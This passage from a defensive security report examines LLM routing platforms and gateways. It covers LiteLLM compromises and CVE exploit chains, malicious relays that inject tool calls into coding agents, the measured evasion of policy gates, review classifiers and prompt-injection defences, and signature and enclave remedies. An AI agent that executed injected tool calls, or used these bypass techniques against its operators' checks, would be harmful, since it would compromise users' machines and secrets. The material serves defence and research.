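| Publication | Direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's own release system, with a signature |
| Official Docker images | Clean | Infected |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes or three hours, depending on the account | About 1 hour 43 minutes |

The new malware was better suited to attacking gateways. It also read the provider keys stored in the gateway's database, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) found that the package also contained a backdoor, which ran each time Python started.

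Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads, though automated systems probably made many of them. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October. But within about four and a half hours of the upload, the thieves were trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could access.

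Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

### Flaws in running gateways

An attacker can also break into a gateway that runs an unaltered copy of LiteLLM. The table shows six of the flaws researchers found in LiteLLM in 2026. A CVE number is a public identifier for a flaw, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

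| Flaw | Access needed | What it gave | Fix | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any valid gateway key | Control of the gateway's settings | 1.83.0 | None reported by LiteLLM |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Any valid gateway key | Commands on the server | 1.83.7 | Yes, on CISA's list |
| CVE-2026-42208 | None | Data from the gateway's database | 1.83.7 | Yes, on CISA's list |
| CVE-2026-59822 | None | Use of connected tools | Patched | Yes, on CISA's list |
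| CVE-2026-59821 | Administrator | Full control of the server | Patched | None described by Wiz |
| CVE-2026-84377 | Any valid gateway key | The provider's key | 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 | None known on December 1, 2026 |

#### Missing permission checks

Because of a missing permission check (CVE-2026-35029), LiteLLM let anyone with a valid key change settings that only an administrator should control. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), an attacker could use this to run code, read files on the server or replace an administrator's username and password. Version 1.83.0 requires the administrator role for these changes.

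#### Commands run during a connection test

CVE-2026-42271 was a vulnerability in LiteLLM's support for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Some MCP tools are programs that the gateway starts with a command. LiteLLM let users test such a tool before saving it, and the test ran whatever command they entered.

Attackers needed a valid key to exploit this flaw on its own. They avoided that requirement by combining it with a second flaw, in how the server read the name of the website a request was meant for. LiteLLM fixed its part of the second flaw in version 1.84.0. Wiz reports that outside researchers have linked the combined attack to Qilin, a ransomware group.

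#### Stolen data and provider keys

CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection vulnerability, which let an attacker send text that the database treated as a command. According to the NixOS security tracker, the attacker could put this text in the authorization header, so outsiders could reach the database and the credentials in it through the gateway's authentication check.

The flaw CVE-2026-84377 let a user add an address to an ordinary request, and the gateway then sent the request there with its own provider key attached, as SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* explains. The user could redirect only their own request, but the whole company's traffic might be billed to the key they received.

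OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) rates this flaw medium severity and suggests upgrading "when convenient". That may be reasonable for a gateway with five trusted users, but in a company that has issued thousands of internal keys, a thief needs only one of them to steal the provider's key.

#### A login check that accepted any token

CVE-2026-59822, a flaw in LiteLLM, let in anyone who sent a token, even a single letter. LiteLLM's connection for MCP tools accepts both LiteLLM keys and login tokens for outside services such as GitHub. Shriki (2026) found in *Off Guard* that when a token was not a valid LiteLLM key, the gateway treated it as a token for an outside service and opened a session without checking it.

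The tools determined what an intruder could do next. A database tool might let them run queries, and a file tool might let them read or change files. Some organisations reduced the damage by limiting which users could reach each tool.

#### From ordinary user to administrator

Researchers at STAR Labs, a security company, showed how several small flaws can add up to full control. They were preparing for Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest whose rules gave them an ordinary user's key to a LiteLLM gateway. In STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch*, they describe a chain that worked on version 1.83.7:

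1. They created a new key and hid an extra permission in a free-form field that the gateway didn't check.
2. The permission let them reach a function for editing user accounts.
3. They edited their own account and made themselves administrators.
4. As administrators, they registered a tool that ran their command on the server.

LiteLLM soon blocked the third step. The team then looked for a new chain in the next version, and built chains for four versions in total.

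An earlier attack chain relied on an optional setting that made the login check fail open, letting requests through when the database was down. The researchers flooded the gateway with made-up keys until its database stopped responding, and the gateway then treated them as administrators. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to find the faulty check and, in only a few minutes, a way to overload the database. Attackers can also use AI models to find such flaws.

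#### Other gateways

Other gateways have similar flaws. New API, the software behind many reseller relays, had one in 2025 (CVE-2025-59146) that let any logged-in user make the server fetch an address of their choice. Wiz warns that any tool that tests an MCP connection by running a command supplied by the user has the same weakness as LiteLLM. Researchers have examined LiteLLM more closely than its rivals, and the company pays for reports of serious flaws, so its longer list of known flaws doesn't show that it is less secure.

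### What attackers did to the honeypots

A honeypot is a server that researchers put online to record attacks. Wiz ran honeypots with LiteLLM and other AI software for 90 days.

Some attackers exploited the MCP connection test by entering a command that downloaded and started a cryptocurrency miner, then returned a normal reply so that the test appeared to succeed. They also deleted the downloaded files while the miner kept running in memory, which left little for an administrator to find.

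Other attackers knew LiteLLM well enough to read its master key from the running program's memory. On honeypots that still used the default master key, they asked the model to name itself, probably to decide whether the access was worth stealing.

Shriki scanned 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet and found that about 295 (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no login. Until a later update, LiteLLM gave every visitor to a server with no login administrator access. The scan couldn't reach gateways on private networks, so it doesn't give a rate for all LiteLLM installations.

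None of the attacks Wiz describes altered a model's response, but this is weak evidence about real gateways because a honeypot has no real users whose agents an attacker could target.

### Redirecting traffic through ordinary settings

An intruder who becomes an administrator doesn't need another flaw to read or alter everyone's traffic. A gateway's settings match each model name to a provider's address and key, and administrators change them whenever they switch hosts. The intruder can replace the provider's address with the address of their own server. Requests then take this path:

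client → company's gateway → intruder's server → provider

Employees see no change in their own settings, and the intruder's server can read and alter messages like any other relay in a chain. The gateway may also send the provider's key with each request. If the intruder uses that key to forward the traffic, the company's bill will look normal too.

LiteLLM lets administrators write guardrails as short Python programs that run on the gateway. A company might use one to remove passwords from prompts, but an intruder could use the same feature to copy the prompts or change the responses. CVE-2026-59821 allowed such a program to take control of the whole server.

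Another ordinary feature, the pass-through endpoint, forwards requests to any address an administrator enters. Shriki showed that an intruder could point it at the internal address where cloud servers collect their temporary credentials, then use them to get into the company's cloud account. LiteLLM doesn't consider this a vulnerability and has not changed the feature.

Upgrading LiteLLM closes the flaw that let the intruder in but doesn't undo the intruder's changes to the settings. A provider address they altered or a guardrail they added keeps working in the new version. After a break-in, the organisation therefore has to compare its settings with a trusted copy. It also has to replace every key the gateway held.

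### A project file that changes the API address

An attacker can redirect a coding agent's API requests without compromising any gateway. Some agents accept an API address from a settings file in the project folder, and a developer who downloads a stranger's project may download such a file with it.

Claude Code had this weakness before version 2.0.65 (CVE-2026-21852). A project's settings file could replace Anthropic's address with an attacker's. When a developer opened the project, Claude Code sent requests to that address, possibly with the developer's API key, before asking whether they trusted the project. Researchers at the security company Check Point described the attack in February 2026.

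A developer who has never signed up for a routing platform can therefore end up using one. The attacker's server can steal the key or forward the requests to Anthropic so that the agent appears to work normally.

### Measures that would have broken each chain

| Attack | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Trivy and the stolen publishing token | Running the scanner where it can't read the token |
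| The exposed master key | Revoking it in May, or giving the tool a GitHub token with fewer permissions |
| Flaws that need a valid gateway key | Upgrading, and revoking keys that nobody uses |
| Flaws that need no key | Upgrading, and keeping the gateway off the public internet |
| The default master key | Setting a unique one before the gateway goes online |
| A changed provider address | Allowing connections only to approved providers, and an alert when the setting changes |
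| A changed address in a project file | Ignoring addresses set by projects, or asking the user before the first request |

A project that uses an add-on such as Trivy's has to specify the hash of the exact code it has checked. Specifying a version number would not have been reliable protection, because TeamPCP moved the version labels. After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its release process, which makes it harder for a scanner to reach a publishing token. This change did not help in October, when the attacker controlled the release process.

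Restricting the gateway's outgoing connections is especially useful because it works against several attacks. A gateway that can connect only to its providers can't send stolen data to models.litellm.cloud, download a mining program or forward a request to an intruder's server. But if the list of approved addresses covers an entire cloud company, an attacker can evade the restriction by renting a server from that company.

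Organisations can also wait a day before installing a new version. LiteLLM and PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours both times, so a one-day delay would have avoided them. But a delay also leaves known flaws open for longer. Wiz finds that attackers often start using a flaw as soon as the fix appears in public code, which shows them where to look. LiteLLM now releases fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry first, so organisations have time to upgrade before the details become public. An organisation that delays ordinary updates still needs a quick way to check and install urgent ones.

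## What can users detect or block on their own?

Software on the user's machine can check each tool call before the agent runs it, without help from the platform or the provider. It can flag commands that look dangerous, but it can't determine whether the model wrote them, because the client never receives the provider's original call for comparison.

### Three defences for the client

Liu and colleagues evaluated three such defences with their research proxy. Crosley gives the results from the full paper.

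| Defence | Ordinary payload injection | Dependency-targeted injection | Conditional delivery | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not tested | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Local log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The researchers used their own scripts to generate both the attacks and the ordinary commands in the test data, so the rates could be quite different on real traffic.

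#### The policy gate

A policy gate has a list of web domains from which the agent may download files and a list of packages it may install. It blocks shell commands that download from other domains or install other packages. In the test it stopped all 1,000 attacks, 500 of each type, and wrongly blocked about 10 of 1,000 ordinary commands, all of them downloads from mirror sites missing from the list.

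The gate needs both lists because dependency-targeted injection gets past a gate that checks only domains. Crosley notes that the paper describes a domain-only gate in one place and a gate with both lists in another. The 100% result is for the gate with both lists.

In another test, an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time. Such an attacker can host the malicious file on an approved domain, or put a script on the machine in advance and later send a harmless-looking command to run it. Liu and colleagues still call the gate "the strongest immediately deployable control", but they consider it only a coarse filter.

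A gate can also let tool calls through when it fails. In Claude Code, a developer can set up a gate as a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call. Crosley warns that if the hook crashes or takes too long, Claude Code falls back to its normal permission check, and in auto-approval mode the call runs. A typing error in the hook's file path disables the gate without any warning, so developers should test it with a command it ought to refuse.

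#### Anomaly screening and the base rate

Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns and how random the arguments look. It missed half of the package swaps, probably because an install command with one misspelt name looks much like any other.

False alarms are a bigger problem, because tampering is rare. If *b* is the share of tool calls that a platform alters, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

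P(altered | alarm) = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If a platform alters one tool call in 10,000 (an invented figure), then 100 calls in a million are altered, and the screening flags 89 of them. It also flags 6.7% of the 999,900 unaltered calls, or about 66,993. Only 89 of the 67,082 alarms are real, or about one in 750.

An agent that makes a tool call every 8.5 seconds, the median gap between agents' requests on OpenRouter, would set off about 28 false alarms an hour. Few developers would keep investigating them. For half the alarms to be real, the platform would have to alter about 7% of all tool calls.

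With a stricter threshold that held false alarms to 1%, the screening found only 43.5% of ordinary injections and almost no package swaps. At the same hypothetical rate of tampering, about one alarm in 230 would be real. For the policy gate, which had 100% detection and 1.0% false alarms, it would be about one in 100. Liu and colleagues recommend using screening mainly to decide which calls to review first.

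#### The local log

The log records each request and response, along with the platform's address, TLS connection details and a hash of the response. It doesn't prevent an attack, but if a relay later turns out to be malicious, the developer can look up which sessions used it, which commands those sessions received and which passwords to replace.

Each log entry took about 1.26 KB in the test. Real entries could be much larger, since an agent's requests average 86,200 tokens, or roughly 345 KB of text at four characters per token. But each request mostly repeats the one before, so storing only the new text can save space.

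Crosley advises removing secrets from the log and keeping it where the platform can't reach it. A file on the developer's machine may not be safe enough, because an injected command could delete it.

### Allowlists and review by a second model

Fu and colleagues tested two defences against their 400 malicious tool calls, using Claude Code in its most permissive mode. One was an allowlist of domains and packages, much like the policy gate, and the other was a second language model that reviewed calls before they ran. Unlike the agents' built-in reviews, these went directly to the reviewing model's official API, so the platform couldn't forge the verdict.

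The reviewer received a short description of the task, the recent tool calls and the call waiting to run. The first check was strongly biased towards blocking, and a more thorough check then re-examined the calls the first had flagged.

The table gives the range across the four injection levels. The last column shows the share of blocked calls that were legitimate.

| Defence | Injected calls blocked | Honest calls among those blocked |
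|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

The allowlist did far worse here than the 100% in Liu and colleagues' test because the attacks were more varied. Liu and colleagues' samples targeted downloads and package installations, which the lists cover. A quarter of Fu and colleagues' calls introduced bugs instead, and a list of domains can't catch a line of code that removes a security check.

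All four reviewers did best at L1, where the attacker's command replaces the whole response. Edits to existing files did not trigger a review. Since 49 of the 400 malicious calls were such edits, even a perfect reviewer could have stopped no more than 88% of the malicious calls.

The last column overstates how precise both defences would be in normal use, because every test run contained an attack. On a platform that rarely or never tampers with calls, nearly every call they blocked would be unaltered.

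A user who can reach one provider directly for reviews may be able to use that provider for the main model as well. Connecting directly only to the reviewer makes most sense when the main model is available only through the platform or costs much less there.

#### Altered code and defences against prompt injection

Detecting altered edits matters because Luo and colleagues used them to hide a vulnerability in a Django bug fix. They tested several detectors on 353 altered exercise solutions and 58 altered Django edits, allowing each detector a 5% false-alarm rate. The best, a perplexity filter, caught 30% of the exercise solutions and 9% of the Django edits. A policy engine caught none. The detectors had little to find because the altered code was valid and plausible.

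Defences against prompt injection also did poorly. Luo and colleagues tested several on AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6. Without a defence, response tampering succeeded in 74.6% of cases. Marking off untrusted text or repeating the user's instructions lowered this only to 52–53%.

A stricter design called CaMeL, in which the agent runs a program written by the model, cut the attack's success rate to 14.5%. But the agent then completed only 37.9% of users' tasks, compared with 87.2% when there was no defence or attacker. The platform also adapted easily by writing its own action into the first line of the program, which raised the attack's success rate to 50.1%.

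### Why a short test cannot clear a platform

A one-time test before relying on a platform can miss delayed attacks. For example, a ten-request test won't detect a relay that starts attacking only after 50 requests.

A short test can still catch relays that attack from the start. In Liu and colleagues' sample of 428 relays, seven injected code without any known trigger and two did so only after a trigger. If a short test caught all seven, two of the remaining 421 would still be malicious, so the risk of choosing a malicious relay would fall from 2.1% to about 0.5%. This estimate is optimistic, because the seven might not have tampered with anything in their first ten requests.

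Sending 60 requests would get past this threshold, but the user doesn't know the threshold, and another operator could set it at 500. The test also has to resemble the user's real work, because a trigger may depend on the project or the agent's settings. Liu and colleagues conclude that no fixed-length test can guarantee that a relay is harmless.

A relay can also change after the test. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend repeating comparisons with fresh answers from the official API, using the same questions and settings. They also found that the public relay-ranking websites they examined don't publish the error rates users need to interpret the scores.

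Response times do little to help users detect tampering. In Luo and colleagues' tests, 74% of the delay that tampering added fell within the normal variation of relay traffic.

### Measures that do not depend on spotting an attack

Users can also limit what a platform can reach, or stop using one. The table compares six measures.

| Measure | What it stops or limits | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
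| Permission prompts | Commands the user recognises as dangerous | Plausible commands, altered answers and copied secrets | Interruptions |
| Sandbox | Damage outside the sandbox | Bad code in the project, and theft of anything the agent can read | Setup for each new tool or connection |
| Tool ban enforced by the client | Calls to forbidden tools | Altered arguments in calls to permitted tools | The agent can't use the tool |
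| Keeping secrets out of prompts | Theft of those secrets | Theft of the rest of the conversation, and all injection | Some tasks need manual steps |
| Pinning named providers | Routing to a host the user has not chosen, if the platform is honest | A dishonest platform, or a break-in at the chosen host | Less failover, and possibly higher prices |
| Direct connection | Everything a platform could do | A dishonest or compromised provider, and prompt injection | Separate accounts and no automatic failover |

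#### Permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. But in a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

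The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. But a command like "pip install demo-chrats" is much harder to spot than a clearly dangerous one.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier that automatically reviews each call. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, which is good evidence that it protects against the model's mistakes. This protection doesn't extend to a hostile platform. Fu and colleagues found that auto mode stopped none of their injected calls, because the platform sits between the agent and the classifier.

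Permission prompts might work better if they appeared less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A developer could approve routine commands in advance and keep prompts for downloads, installations and anything outside the project. This doesn't help if the approval rules are too broad. Anthropic reports that 43% of active command-line users have a rule that in practice allows almost anything, such as one approving any Python command.

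#### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the damage even if nobody notices the injected command. If the sandbox contains only a copy of the project and has no general internet access, the command can't read the developer's other files or download more malware. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

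Blocking an agent's internet access doesn't stop all theft, because the agent must still be able to reach the routing platform. If a malicious platform injects a command that prints a password file, the agent runs it and sends the output back to the platform in its next request. Passwords are safe from this attack only if they are kept outside the agent's sandbox.

A sandbox also can't protect against bad code that the developer later accepts. Luo and colleagues' Django vulnerability would do no harm inside a sandbox, but attackers could exploit it once the developer published the website.

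#### Tool bans enforced by the client

Wu and colleagues recommend enforcing tool permissions in the client, since four of the relays they tested returned tool calls that the request had forbidden. The client knows which tools it offered and can reject any other call before running it. This check adds almost no overhead and works whether an attack or a faulty format conversion caused the forbidden call.

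A filter that checks only tool names cannot detect changed arguments. Such a filter caught none of Luo and colleagues' altered code, because the platform had kept the original tool names.

#### Keeping secrets out of prompts

As Xie and colleagues point out, a defence that checks only responses can't protect secrets in requests. The platform has already read them by the time the response arrives. The user has to remove secrets before the request leaves the machine, because a filter on the gateway runs too late to protect them from an intruder there.

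Filters miss credentials in unfamiliar formats, and some tasks require a password. In those cases the user can limit the damage with a key that expires soon and gives access only to a test database. Crosley also advises replacing any credential that has passed through a platform the user later distrusts.

#### Pinning named providers

By default, OpenRouter sends a small share of requests even to hosts that perform badly, so it notices when they improve. A user who trusts only one host can add this to each request:

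```json
"provider": {
  "only": ["anthropic"],
  "allow_fallbacks": false
}
```

Listing preferred providers in order doesn't stop a request from going to others, because backups stay on by default. If the user turns backups off, the request fails when the chosen provider can't serve it, according to Genkit's *OpenRouter plugin*.

Pinning is only an instruction to the platform, and the client has no proof that the platform followed it.

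#### Connecting directly

Of the measures in the table, only a direct connection removes the platform from the path. The user should check the address in the agent's settings, because a project file or an old configuration may still point to a relay.

Luo and colleagues note that connecting directly to a provider prevents an intermediary from altering responses, but users lose the convenience of reaching many providers through one connection. A direct connection may not be possible for people in countries where the provider doesn't offer its service. An organisation can instead run its own gateway, but it must keep the software patched.

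Users can decide for each task whether to use a routing platform. They could connect directly to the model provider for a coding agent that runs commands and holds passwords, and use a platform to compare models on public text, where a wrong answer or a leaked prompt would do little harm.

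## Can signatures or sealed hardware restore the missing guarantee?

A client can't tell which parts of a routed response the provider wrote. Researchers have tried two main remedies. The provider can sign its responses so that the client can detect any later change, or the platform can process messages inside sealed hardware, where its operator can't read or alter them. Working prototypes of both exist, but the big providers and platforms would have to adopt them before most users could benefit.

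### The email precedent

An email passes through several servers, and each one can read and change it. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a widely used standard, lets the recipient detect changes. The sender's mail server signs the message body and selected header lines with a private key that only it holds, and publishes the matching public key in the internet's directory of domain names. The receiving server looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. Servers in between can still forward the message, but altering a signed part makes the signature invalid.

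A DKIM email signature can exclude header lines that servers add in transit and ignore changes in spacing, so that ordinary forwarding doesn't break it. A signature on model responses needs similar tolerance, because honest routing platforms reformat what they forward.

### How sign-c works

Luo and colleagues applied this idea to agents in a scheme called sign-c. It needs a signing program at the provider and a small program on the user's machine, which sits between the agent and the platform:

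1. The local program signs the agent's request. The provider's program checks that signature before the model sees the request.
2. When the model responds, the provider's program reduces the response to a canonical form, a standard representation of only the fields that determine what the agent does. These are the identifier, name and arguments of each tool call, in order, and the reason the model stopped.
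3. It signs a record that ties the response to the request.
4. The platform forwards the response and the signature.
5. The local program rebuilds the record from what it received. It gives the tool call to the agent only if the record matches and the signature is valid.

The signed record is

*b* = (*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))),

where *s* is the session, *t* the turn, *q* the request and *c* the part of the response that the agent executes. κ is the conversion to canonical form, and H is a hash. The session and turn stop a platform from replaying a genuine tool call from earlier in the conversation.

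Suppose the provider sends this tool call:

```json
{"id": "call_abc123", "name": "run_command",
 "arguments": {"command": "npm test"}}
```

The platform's software reads it and writes it out again with the fields in a different order:

```json
{"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "npm test"},
 "id": "call_abc123"}
```

Both versions run the same command, but their text differs, so hashing the exact text gives two different hashes. The canonical form always lists the identifier, name and arguments in the same order, so its hash is the same for both.

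| What the platform does | Signature over the exact message | Signature over the canonical form |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards it unchanged | Valid | Valid |
| Reorders the fields | Invalid | Valid |
| Replaces "npm test" with another command | Invalid | Invalid |
| Rewrites the text the user reads | Invalid | Valid |

The last row shows the cost of this tolerance, which is that written answers stay unprotected.

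#### Pinning and encryption

A hostile platform could delete the signature. To detect this, the local program stores the provider's public key in advance, along with a rule that this provider signs every response. This practice, called pinning, makes a missing signature as suspicious as a wrong one. The platform can then forward the genuine tool call or refuse service, but it can't alter the call unnoticed.

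The key and the rule have to reach the user by a path the platform doesn't control. The local program can fetch them directly from the provider's website, or they can come with the program's signed installer. Neither method protects a customer who gets the installer from a dishonest reseller.

Pinning also restricts failover. If the platform switches to a host whose key the client hasn't pinned, the client rejects the response, so the user has to pin every host they are willing to use.

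sign-c can also encrypt the message body between the local program and the provider, leaving only routing fields such as the model name readable. This prevents the platform from reading secrets. It also gives requests clearer protection, because the canonical form consists of tool calls and a stop reason, and Luo and colleagues don't spell out how much of an ordinary prompt the request signature covers.

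#### Test results

Luo and colleagues ran sign-c with the New API gateway software, using their own signing program in place of a provider's. They replayed the altered exercise solutions and Django edits that most other detectors had missed, and sign-c rejected all of them while accepting the unaltered originals. On AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, it cut the success rate of response tampering from 74.6% to zero. The agent completed 80.9% of users' tasks, compared with 87.2% with no attack or defence, perhaps because rejecting an altered response can interrupt a task.

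The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each call. The model took a median of 17.8 seconds, so the scheme increased latency by 0.0167%. For a model that answers in one second, the increase would be about 0.3%, which is still hard to notice.

sign-c wrongly rejected none of 694 genuine AgentDojo responses. If these were independent, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as 0.4%, or nearly two an hour for an agent that sends a request every 8.5 seconds. The result also covers only reordered fields and changed spacing. Luo and colleagues did not test streamed responses that the platform reassembles, or conversion between providers' formats. Conversion is a harder case because even the stop reason changes: Anthropic's API uses "tool_use" where OpenAI's uses "tool_calls".

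### Signing the whole answer

A signature can also cover the written answer and the token count. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signing the complete response together with the request. The client chooses which request fields must stay the same and which must stay absent. For example, if the client requires that the request have no list of tools and the platform adds one, the check fails.

Honest platforms sometimes need to change a request or response. In AEX, a platform that shortens a prompt signs a receipt linking the hash of the original to the hash of the shortened version. The client accepts the change only if it trusts that platform. The receipt shows who made the change but not that it was harmless.

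Streaming needs an extra step because an agent may act before the answer is complete. AEX hashes each piece of the stream together with the result for all the pieces before it:

chain<sub>*i*</sub> = H(chain<sub>*i*−1</sub>, H<sub>*i*</sub>),

where H<sub>*i*</sub> is the hash of piece *i* and its position. The chain starts from the hash of the request. Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes every later value. The provider can sign values partway through, so the client can verify the beginning of an answer before the rest arrives. If an approved platform has rewritten the answer, the client has to wait for the end.

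Guan tested a prototype only on simulated services. He also points out that a valid signature doesn't prove which model the provider ran or rule out hidden instructions that the provider added.

### AEGIS: checking the platform before sending

Signatures require the provider's cooperation. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues published AEGIS, a routing platform that needs no changes at the provider. It relies instead on an enclave, a region of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program running in the enclave by a hash of its exact code, called a measurement.

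AEGIS puts only the code that handles messages inside the enclave. A request goes through these steps:

1. Beforehand, the operator publishes the source code and records its measurement in a public log. The user, or a coding agent working for them, reviews the code, builds it and confirms that the measurement matches.
2. At the start of a session, a program on the user's machine sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing that number, the measurement and a hash of the certificate for the connection.
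3. The local program sends the request only if all of these are correct.
4. The enclave asks the operator's ordinary software which account to use. The reply names a provider and supplies its API key. The enclave looks up the provider's address in a list built into its own code, so the operator can't substitute another address.
5. The enclave forwards the request unchanged and returns the response unchanged. It reports only token counts, status and timing to the operator.

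The operator still checks customers' keys, schedules requests and handles billing, but never has the conversation in readable form. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old attestation, and the certificate hash stops it from presenting a genuine attestation that belongs to a different connection.

#### Tests and delay

Xie and colleagues built AEGIS on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They tried Liu and colleagues' four attacks: payload injection, dependency-targeted injection, conditional delivery and secret exfiltration. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. This result confirms that the design removes the operator's access, but it isn't a detection rate like those for filters. Attempts to redirect the enclave to another server or change the certificate after the check also failed.

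The code that handles messages is 851 lines long. To test whether users could realistically review it, Xie and colleagues planted ten security faults, one at a time, and asked coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten, OpenAI's Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The researchers present the exercise only as a pilot, and a malicious operator would probably hide a fault more carefully.

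For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same router without an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave and its checks added about two. Larger requests took longer, at 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. The average agent request on OpenRouter is roughly 345 KB, so its delay would fall between those of the small and one-megabyte requests. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. All 300 test requests through OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google's Gemini succeeded.

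AEGIS protects a message only until it reaches the next service, which can be another routing platform such as OpenRouter. If that platform doesn't use an enclave, its operator can read and change everything that passes through it.

#### What AEGIS assumes and what still leaks

AEGIS assumes that the provider is honest and that the enclave hardware is secure. Users therefore have to trust Amazon. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have broken other kinds of enclave. The enclave also relies on public certificate authorities to identify the provider, so it could accept an impostor with a fraudulent certificate.

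Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program is safe. Few users will review and rebuild every release. AEGIS lets users accept any new version signed with a key they already trust, but that would not stop an attack like the one on LiteLLM in October 2026, when an intruder made the company's own release system sign malware.

The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, the customer's account, the provider and the token counts. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed the text of streamed answers from the sizes of their encrypted pieces. An operator is well placed to do this because it sees every piece and can train a reconstruction model on its own conversations. The enclave could hide the sizes by padding the pieces, but the prototype doesn't.

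The operator's ordinary software also keeps the provider keys. An intruder who breaks into it can't read customers' prompts but can still use those keys at the operator's expense.

### Earlier attested gateways

AEGIS was not the first gateway to use enclaves. Xie and colleagues compare it with gateways from OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala, and with Portcullis, an academic system from 2025.

They found that the OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala gateways let the client check the attestation only after it has sent its message. If the check then fails, the client can reject the response, but its secrets have already left the machine. These gateways also transform requests inside the enclave. Their attestation therefore shows that a particular program ran, and the user has to study a larger program to learn what it may change. By the same counting method, OpenGradient's gateway had 10,434 lines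 of code and AEGIS had 1,236. (The count of 851 covers less of the code.)

The extra code in OpenGradient's gateway supports more providers, hides the user's network identity and issues signed receipts that the user can check later. Portcullis replaces sensitive details in the prompt and restores them in the response, mainly to protect the user's privacy from the provider. The replacement could break a tool call that needs the exact value.

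### Signed records of the route and the bill

AEGIS lets the operator choose among approved providers and keep the billing records. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, use an enclave to control the choice of provider and the billing records as well. With each request, the client sends a contract that lists the acceptable models, providers and addresses, the failures that permit a fallback, the maximum number of attempts and the prices. The enclave combines the contract with the operator's own rules and allows only what both permit.

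Suppose the contract requires provider A first and permits B only if A times out.

| What happened | Does the client accept it? |
|---|---|
| A answered | Yes |
| A timed out, then B answered | Yes |
| B answered without an attempt at A | No |
| A failed for a reason that doesn't permit fallback, then B answered | No |
| A timed out, then B answered from an address not in the contract | No |

This stops a platform from inventing a failure as an excuse to use a cheaper provider, but the operator can still cause a real one. It controls the enclave's network connection and can delay traffic to A until the request times out.

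When the answer is complete, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, a hash of the response, the provider's token count and the expected charge. If *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of input tokens, *n*<sub>c</sub> the cached ones among them and *n*<sub>o</sub> the output tokens, then

charge = (*p*<sub>i</sub>(*n*<sub>i</sub> − *n*<sub>c</sub>) + *p*<sub>c</sub>*n*<sub>c</sub> + *p*<sub>o</sub>*n*<sub>o</sub>) / 1,000,000,

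where each *p* is the agreed price per million tokens of that type.

With such a record, the customer could have compared the signed charge with relay R11's bill and found the extra input tokens. The record can't show whether the provider counted the tokens correctly.

Provider keys are also safer in this design than in AEGIS, because their owner encrypts them for the enclave and the operator's ordinary software never handles them in plaintext.

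In a test on one computer without an enclave, the contract, encryption and record together added 0.44 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile latency of single requests. Peak capacity was about 21% lower than a plain gateway's. Wang and Tian completed 30 live requests through an Amazon enclave, but each contract allowed only one route. They tested fallback only with simulated provider responses.

The signed record reveals some information to the operator because it contains a hash of the request. Someone who suspects that a user sent one of two known prompts can hash both and see which one matches. A platform can also withhold the record. Wang and Tian advise that applications show text as it arrives but wait for the record before doing anything irreversible that depends on the complete result.

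### What each design covers

The table assumes that the provider cooperates with sign-c and AEX, and that the client rejects anything that fails its checks.

| Problem | sign-c | AEX | AEGIS | Wang and Tian's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered requests | Detected, most clearly with encryption | Detected in the fields the client chose | Prevented | Prevented, apart from changes needed to call the provider |
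| Altered responses | Detected in tool calls only | Detected | Prevented | Prevented |
| Secrets copied by the platform | Prevented only with encryption | Not covered | Prevented, apart from what sizes and timing reveal | Prevented, apart from guesses checked against hashes |
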